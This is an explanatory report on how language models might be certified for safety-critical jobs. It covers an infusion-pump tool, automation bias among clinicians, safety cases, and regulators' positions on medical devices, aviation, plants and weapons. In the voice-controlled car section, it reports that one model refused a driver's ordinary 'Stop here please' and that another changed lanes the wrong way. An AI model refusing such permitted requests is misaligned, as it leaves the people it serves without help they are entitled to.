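Suppose the infusion tool gives a probability to each of three readings of a note: stop, continue or change the rate. The hospital collects 999 notes for which clinicians have recorded the correct reading. For each note, the software calculates a score of 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct reading. It takes the 990th lowest score, say 0.93, as the cutoff. For a new note, the set includes every reading that the model gives a probability of at least 7%. If the model gives the stop note 60% for "stop", 35% for "continue" and 5% for "change", the set contains "stop" and "continue", and the software calls a clinician.

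The guarantee requires the notes to be exchangeable, which means that every order in which the old notes and the new one could have arrived is equally likely. The new note's score is then equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking of all 1,000 scores, so it has at least a 99% chance of being among the lowest 990. In general, if *α* is the permitted share of misses,

P(the set contains the right answer) ≥ 1 − *α*

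This guarantee holds on average over all notes, not for each one. If 1% of notes concern newborns, the set could be wrong for every newborn and right for everyone else, and the guarantee would still hold. It also doesn't apply separately to the notes that get a single answer, on which the software acts without a clinician. If 90% of notes get a single answer and all the misses are among them, the error rate for those notes is 1.1%, not 1%. The guarantee no longer holds if the notes change, such as when doctors start using a new abbreviation.

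Strict targets again require a large number of test cases. With *n* notes and a target miss rate of *α*, conformal prediction can produce a useful cutoff only if *n* + 1 is at least 1/*α*. With fewer notes, it has to include every possible answer in every set. For a miss rate of one in a million, the hospital needs at least 999,999 notes with correct readings, about as many as the tool would receive in six months of shadow use. Conformal prediction is therefore better suited to deciding which notes a clinician should see than to proving that the rest are safe.

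### Professionals given wrong advice

If a nurse approves each proposal, the system depends on her noticing the wrong ones. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that people who supervise automation tend either to ignore it or to trust it completely, which is known as automation bias. They add that experts can persist with a mistaken idea despite good evidence. In 1989, a fan blade broke in the left engine of a Boeing 737 near Kegworth in England, and smoke filled the cabin. On earlier versions of the aircraft, the cabin's air came from the right engine, so the pilots shut that one down, even though several instruments correctly showed that the fault was on the left. The left engine then failed, and 47 people died.

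*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in Pakistan that measured how wrong advice from AI affects doctors' diagnoses. Forty-four doctors diagnosed six written cases with advice from GPT-4o, which they were free to ignore. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. For half of them, the researchers put deliberate errors into the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for the others. If both groups did equally well on the three cases where both received sound advice, the errors lowered scores on the other three by about 23 percentage points.

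*Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 28 pathology experts who estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images. AI advice improved their estimates overall, but the researchers also measured a 7% rate of automation bias, in which wrong advice led an expert to abandon a correct estimate. Time pressure didn't make this more frequent, though it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

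Both studies were small, and neither shows how often a nurse would approve a dangerous infusion rate. They do show that training and expertise don't make a reviewer's judgement independent of the advice under review. A safety case therefore can't apply the error rate of nurses who work alone to nurses who approve a model's proposals.

### Why rare errors are the hardest to catch

The wrong advice in the Pakistani trial was also far more common than it would be in a good product. A nurse who reviews 10,000 proposals a year will see about one dangerous proposal a year if the tool fails dangerously once in 10,000 requests, and about one a century if it exactly meets its target. She will almost never find a mistake, so she gets little practice at recognising one and has good reason to expect that the next proposal is fine too.

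Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) measured this effect in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*. They added mammograms with known results to the normal work of a breast screening service, where cancer is rare, and radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When radiologists read the same images in a session where half showed cancer, they missed 12%.

A better model can thus make its reviewer worse. If a model's failures became ten times rarer but the nurse's miss rate rose from 12% to 30%, undetected failures would become only four times rarer. A hospital that measured its nurses' miss rate with an older, worse model would overestimate the share of a newer model's failures that they would catch.

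### What helps reviewers notice

One remedy is to have the nurse decide on a rate before she sees the tool's proposal, and let software compare the two. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested designs of this kind with 199 people on a nutrition task. People were less likely to follow wrong advice with these designs than when they were simply shown the AI's answer with an explanation, but they gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most. Deciding first also takes up most of the time the tool was supposed to save, so the hospital might require it only for drugs like heparin and noradrenaline, where a mistake can kill quickly.

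The hospital can also plant dangerous proposals among the real ones, as it would to check an automated grader, and use software to stop them from reaching a pump. Airports similarly project images of fictitious weapons onto X-rays of real luggage. The planted errors should include misreadings of notes. They keep reviewers in practice and let the hospital measure how many the reviewers miss.

Sending nurses only the doubtful cases makes errors more common among the cases they review. If a second model flags 2% of the notes and those contain three quarters of the dangerous proposals, the proposals that nurses see are about 37 times as likely to be dangerous as the average proposal. But nurses then never see the quarter of dangerous proposals that the second model also missed, and people may be the best check on those errors. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of three older models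 that forecast events had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. A hospital that relies on flags should also have nurses review a random sample of the notes that no model flagged.

If nurses instead review everything, they can catch some of the dangerous proposals that the second model misses. Suppose the second model misses 26% of dangerous proposals and the nurses miss 30% of those that remain. Together they let through about 8%, so the infusion tool could meet its target with a model that fails dangerously once in 78,000 requests. Testing that model would take about 234,000 notes instead of three million. But the 30% has to be measured on proposals that the second model has approved, because a note that misleads two models may well mislead a nurse too.

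## What safety cases and authorities accept today

Before a hospital switches the infusion tool on, it has to assemble the measurements of the model, its guard and its reviewers into a safety case, and an assessor has to decide whether to accept it. So far, official bodies have mostly published advice and drafts about language models, and they are much more willing to let a model advise people than act alone.

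### A short safety case for the infusion tool

The claim is that the system as a whole lets a dangerous rate reach a patient at most once in a million requests. The operational design domain is typed notes about adults on forty listed drugs, with one fixed version of the model. The doctor ticks "stop", "continue" or "change" beside each note. A second model checks each proposal, a nurse approves it, and the pump accepts rates only through the guard.

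The hospital lists the ways a patient could still receive a dangerous rate and assigns each a share of its allowed one failure per million requests. The tool and the shares below are fictional.

| Hazard | Failures allowed per million | Protection and evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate too high for anyone of that weight | 0.1 | Dose limits, tested on every combination of drug, weight and rate | The recorded weight may be wrong |
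| Order to stop read as an order to continue | 0.2 | Guard compares the rate with the ticked box; trial of how often doctor and model both err | A confused doctor may write an unclear note and tick the wrong box |
| Believable but wrong rate | 0.5 | Second model and nurse; long test of the first model | Real errors may be harder to spot than planted ones |
| Note outside the approved domain | 0.1 | Ordinary software checks drug, ward and age | A new abbreviation gets through |
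| Guard rejects a rate and nobody responds in time | 0.1 | Alarm with a time limit; records of response times | Night shifts may be slower |

The argument depends mostly on the believable but wrong rates, such as 16 ml/h instead of 12, because no fixed rule detects them. With the miss rates assumed earlier, 26% for the second model and 30% for the nurses, 7.8% of these errors get past both. To keep undetected errors within 0.5 per million requests, the first model can make such an error at most once in about 156,000 requests. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 468,000 notes with no such error. The two miss rates also come from tests, and when three results each have 95% confidence, the confidence that all three hold is guaranteed only to be at least 85%.

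If the second model and the nurses each miss half of the real errors, a quarter get through instead of 7.8%. Believable wrong rates alone would then cause up to 1.6 failures per million, and the total would be about 2.1, twice the target. An assessor who suspects this can ask for miss rates measured on errors the model has made. If the hospital can't supply them, the assessor can approve a smaller domain, such as drugs for which a moderately wrong rate does little harm, or allow a staged release.

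### The BIG argument

The hospital's list of hazards may be incomplete, and a case can look strong only because nobody thought of an important hazard. In *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, Habli, Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York (2025) propose a template for the whole case, which they call balanced, integrated and grounded. A balanced case weighs safety against other values, such as privacy and fairness. An integrated case connects technical evidence with the people and organisation around the system. A grounded case follows established safety practice, such as starting from hazards.

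The template links four arguments. One of them, the ethical argument, has to show that the people affected share the benefits and risks fairly, and that no group bears only risk. For example, nurses might spend so long checking the tool's proposals for adults that newborns wait longer for their drugs. Newborns are outside the tool's domain, so they would bear a risk without any benefit, and a failure rate per request would not measure that harm.

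The system argument has to show that the system stays safe both inside and outside its intended conditions. Habli and colleagues cite a study of how intensive care staff give infusions in practice. Official procedure suggests that nurses should always have a written prescription first, but in an emergency, or when a doctor is too busy to write one, they may start the drug and get the prescription later. This practice creates a hazard missing from the table above. Until the doctor writes the new order, the latest note is out of date, and the infusion tool could propose the old rate. The hospital would need a way for the nurse to suspend the tool.

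The third argument covers a model trained for one purpose. Habli and colleagues' example is a system that learned to recommend treatment for sepsis, including doses of vasopressors, which raise blood pressure. A sudden large change in dose can harm the patient. The original system recommended such a change in 35% of cases, while clinicians had made one in 3% of the same cases. The researchers gave the system information about the previous dose and penalised large changes during training, which reduced the share to 8%. They could link a clinical hazard to a change in training and a measured improvement, although the system still recommended large changes nearly three times as often as clinicians made them.

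The fourth argument covers general-purpose models, including language models. Existing templates for this argument mostly concern catastrophic abilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, and don't help a hospital find out whether a model misreads the word "hold". The hospital needs evidence about its own use of the model. Unlike the sepsis researchers, who changed how their own model was trained, the hospital usually can't change how a supplier trains the model. It can only choose a model, instruct it, test it and add safeguards around it.

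A template also can't supply the evidence. Habli and colleagues call for case studies of real AI systems, and acknowledge critics who say there is little robust evidence that regulating through safety cases works. After a British Nimrod aircraft was lost over Afghanistan in 2006, a review showed how a safety case can become paperwork that does little for safety. The main advantage of safety cases for new technology is that regulators can set a goal and leave developers to show how they meet it, instead of writing detailed rules that soon go out of date.

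### A safety case for a voice-controlled car

In *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026), Feakins, Habli and colleagues wrote part of a safety case for Talk2Drive, an existing open-source prototype for controlling a car by voice, and marked the claims they couldn't support. A speech recognition model turns the driver's words into text, a language model chooses a command such as "stop" or "change lane left", and the software carries it out.

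The safety case focuses on one hazard, steering too late, which could happen because the language model responds too slowly or doesn't do what the driver intends. ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI in road vehicles, treats the second cause as a problem of "value alignment", which includes doing what people expect of the system.

For each of four models, the researchers spoke 30 commands into a laptop, ten each for motorways, junctions and car parks. The last column of the table is the distance a car would travel at 100 km/h during the longest delay.

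| Model | Average delay | Longest delay | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.8 s | 4.6 s | 128 m |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.1 s | 4.5 s | 126 m |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.7 s | 5.2 s | 145 m |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 17.5 s (language model only) | 105 s | 2.9 km |

Feakins and colleagues conclude that models that reason at length before answering are unsuitable for cars. This conclusion is broad, since they completed testing on only one such model in one configuration and abandoned a test of another because it was too slow. But even the fastest model's longest delay was far too long for steering.

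The models also made some alarming choices. When the driver said "Stop here please", GPT-3.5 Turbo replied that it could not assist with that request, while the other three stopped. When the driver asked to slow down and move to the right lane, speech recognition passed no text to Claude Opus 4.5, which chose to change to the left lane. In another run, speech recognition transcribed an English sentence as Welsh, and GPT-5.2 still issued a command, which happened to match the expected one.

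The models' choices matched a simple list of keyword rules 57% to 70% of the time, but this doesn't measure accuracy. The rules map "Please speed up" to a lane change, so a model that chose differently might have been right. Feakins and colleagues present the tests as proof that such failures can happen and make no claim about how often. The refusal also came from the oldest of the four models.

The safety argument has three main gaps. Delays are too long, the models make enough errors that a manufacturer would have to adapt and test them extensively for driving, and nobody has worked out how a safety monitor would operate. The delays are probably the easiest to fix, because engineers can measure them, use faster models, and have ordinary software ignore any command that arrives too late. A stop button would also let the driver stop the car without going through the language model. The monitor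 is harder to design because it would have to interpret the driver's words to detect, for example, that the model chose left when the driver said right.

A car maker, like a hospital, has little control over the training data or design of a model it buys, but the usual methods for assuring machine learning in vehicles involve checking both.

### Industrial plants

In December 2025, the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, and eight other agencies, from seven countries in all, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. It advises that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, the systems that control physical processes such as dams, water treatment and traffic signals, because AI may not be reliable enough and can make up plausible but false information.

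They still see uses for language models in business networks, such as planning work or analysing data exported from the plant. They recommend exporting that data without giving the AI system a permanent connection back into the plant, which would stop a model's misreading from directly affecting a valve. The AI used near the machinery is mostly smaller predictive models, such as those that detect early signs of a fault.

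Where AI does take part in control, CISA and its partners want human oversight and a way to return to conventional automation or manual operation. They also warn that operators who rely on AI may overlook problems it fails to detect and lose the skill to run the plant by hand. They suggest training staff to check AI output against other evidence, such as a separate temperature sensor or their own senses. This check is sensible because a separate sensor doesn't make the same mistakes as the model.

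The document is guidance, so a plant that ignores it doesn't automatically break a law. It also doesn't specify a failure rate below which the advice would change.

### Aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is developing rules for AI in stages. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) describes four levels of AI. Level 0 AI processes information in the background, and level 1 AI assists a person. Level 2 AI can act under human oversight, and level 3 AI operates with little or no human intervention. The evidence has to match the risk and how far people rely on the AI. If an aviation company fully and independently checks a tool's output, the tool may need no approval of its own. If the company relies on unchecked output for a safety-related task, the tool does need approval. EASA adds that having a human "in the loop" is not enough, because that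 person also needs a workable role, training and the means to override the system.

EASA published its first proposed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025. They cover supervised and unsupervised machine learning, with generative AI to follow later, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. In June, EASA (2026) opened a consultation on broader draft guidance that extends to level 3. This draft covers generative AI, including language models, according to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an essay on its opening chapters. The draft would allow ready-made language models only under strict limits on how serious the consequences of a failure could be.

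The draft also accepts that nobody can check every behaviour of a learning system. Since engineers can't trace each output to a requirement, they would have to define the operational design domain precisely and show that the system stays within it. They could do this for the infusion tool's listed drugs but not for the wording doctors use.

Airlines are already looking at advisory uses of language models. At an event reported by EASA, the Lufthansa Group described its investigation of a troubleshooting assistant based on one. A mechanic who follows a bad suggestion may lose an hour, but the aircraft must still pass its usual checks before it flies.

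The US FAA's July 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* is a plan for developing assurance methods. It contains no separate criteria for language models, so an applicant who wanted to use one in a flight control system would still have to meet existing limits, such as 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per flight hour.

### Medical devices and road vehicles

US law treats medical software that advises a professional differently from software that replaces the professional's judgement. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that advises health professionals from the FDA's rules for devices. One condition is that the professionals can review the basis for its recommendations themselves, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software. The Act doesn't mention language models. An infusion tool that sent rates straight to the pump could not use this exemption.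 A tool that only suggested rates would have a better chance, though the other conditions might still rule it out.

Automation bias weakens the reasoning behind that exemption, because a nurse who can review a tool's recommendations may stop doing so. The nurse would then be relying on a tool that no independent evidence supports.

For road vehicles, Feakins and colleagues could apply two international standards to a language model. ISO 21448 covers hazards caused by a function that isn't good enough for its task, such as one that responds too late. ISO/PAS 8800 has only a few short sections suggesting ways to keep an AI system's behaviour in line with what people want. One suggestion is to specify the values the system should follow. Developers mostly do this for a language model by writing instructions in the prompt, but they can't rely on the model to follow them.

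| Field | Position on language models | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial plants | Advised against for safety decisions; accepted for business tasks | Guidance |
| European aviation | Included in draft guidance within strict limits; not yet in the proposed specifications | Drafts |
| US aviation | No separate criteria; existing safety limits apply | Plan for future methods |
| US medical devices | Not mentioned in the 2016 Act; some advisory software is exempt | Law |
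| Road vehicles | Not singled out; little detail on their particular problems | Industry standards |

None of these documents states how a developer could certify a language model to act alone where a mistake could kill someone. That omission isn't a ban, and EASA's requirements may soon become more specific. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the agency is moving toward separate requirements for each area of aviation.

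### Weapons

The most public dispute about reliability has been between Anthropic and the US Department of War, over weapons. In February 2026, Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) that the most advanced AI systems were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human involvement. He supported partially autonomous weapons and thought that fully autonomous ones might eventually prove critical to national defence. Anthropic also refused to allow the use of its models for mass domestic surveillance, but its reason was that such surveillance is incompatible with democratic values.

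According to Amodei, the Department replied that it would contract only with AI companies that accept "any lawful use" of their models. It threatened to remove Anthropic from its systems, to label the company a supply chain risk, and to use the Defense Production Act to force it to drop its restrictions. Amodei refused. He added that Anthropic had offered to work with the Department to make the systems more reliable, and that the Department had not accepted.

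The Department's condition is about who decides how the military uses a model, and a use can be lawful even if the model is bad at it. Amodei's statement gives no failure rate or test results to support his view, so it isn't a safety case either. It still carries some weight because it is an admission by a supplier that stood to lose a large customer.

In *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control*, Cummings (2025) calls for a wider ban. She wants governments and other organisations to prohibit generative AI from controlling, directing, guiding or governing any weapon until people can successfully model and predict its hallucinations. Amodei accepts weapons that keep a person involved, but Cummings's ban would cover some of these too. The methods for forecasting rare failures are a first step towards meeting her condition, but their errors are still large and they cover only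 failures that the tester has defined in advance.

Another proposal is to keep models out of autonomous weapons by offering them only over the internet. CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* quotes a company representative who argues that this works because such weapons need a model on board. The restriction would probably prevent some uses, but a model in a data centre could still choose a target and send it to a weapon that runs simpler software. Cummings's ban would cover that case because it includes remote control.

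A guard would help with only part of the problem. Conventional navigation can keep the drone inside a permitted area, as it can a civilian drone. But to check whether a person in that area is a soldier or a farmer, the guard would have to interpret the scene as the AI does. Holding fire is a safe state for the farmer, but it may leave the drone's own side exposed to attack.

### Comparing a tool with the people it would replace

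Soldiers also misidentify targets, and nobody can predict exactly when. Cummings's condition is therefore stricter than any standard we apply to people. The same objection applies to the infusion tool's target. If a tool does a job more safely than the people who do it now, a regulator who rejects it for missing a strict target leaves patients with the more dangerous option.

Average accuracy alone can't show which option is more dangerous. In an invented example, an AI system and a group of doctors diagnose the same 100 difficult simulated cases. The AI gets 80 right, and the doctors average 40.

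The AI is wrong 20 times and the doctors 60 times, so the AI makes more dangerous mistakes only if its wrong answers are more than three times as likely to be dangerous as theirs. That margin is considerable, but a researcher would have to grade the wrong answers for harm to know whether it is enough. A model that solves rare, difficult cases but misses an obvious heart attack could still have an excellent average. Real doctors can also examine the patient, call a specialist or change their minds the next day, which a simulated case may not allow.

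Rejecting the infusion tool could lead to many more dangerous infusion rates. Suppose nurses working without the tool set a dangerous rate once in 20,000 notes, or 100 times a year, and the whole system with the tool does so once in 200,000 notes, or ten times a year. The system would fail five times as often as its target allows, but rejecting it would mean 90 more dangerous rates every year.

The comparison also reduces the testing needed to show with 95% confidence that the system is safer than the nurses. The hospital needs 60,000 notes without a dangerous failure, or about 11 days of notes, instead of three million. But it also has to know how often the nurses fail. To estimate that within about 20%, it would have to find around 100 of their dangerous errors, which would take a year of notes at the assumed rate. It can't rely on incident reports, because staff don't notice or report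 every error. A fair baseline would also include the pharmacists, alarms and dose limits that already protect patients.

Even a reliable comparison of averages leaves out how failures are distributed. An average of ten dangerous rates a year could mean ten unrelated mistakes every year, or none for nine years and then a hundred in one week in the tenth, after an update makes the tool misread a common phrase on every pump. Hospitals can cope with scattered errors more easily than with a hundred at once. The tool might also harm patients whom nurses would have treated correctly, so one group could be worse off even with fewer dangerous rates overall. The ethical part of the BIG argument is meant to reveal this.

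Dai and colleagues argue that expected performance is a weak guide for high-stakes systems because rare events can account for most of the harm. They cite a recall that the driverless taxi company Waymo disclosed in December 2025, over software that could make its cars pass stopped school buses. Human drivers do this too, but a software fault can repeat the mistake across a whole fleet. However, the company can also correct every car at once, which nobody can do with human drivers.

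Comparison with the present system doesn't always favour the language model. A model that reads notes has to match tired people, but one that flew an airliner would have to match autopilots and crews whose safety record is already extremely good. Showing that it was at least as safe would take almost as much evidence as the existing targets require.

The case for accepting a tool that misses its target is therefore strongest when people currently do the job with a known and fairly high error rate, a guard limits the worst outcomes, and the hospital can withdraw the tool quickly. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* describes a limited version of this idea in EASA's draft. If an applicant shows that an AI system makes operations safer overall, EASA could reduce the required level of assurance by one step, except for the most catastrophic kinds of failure.
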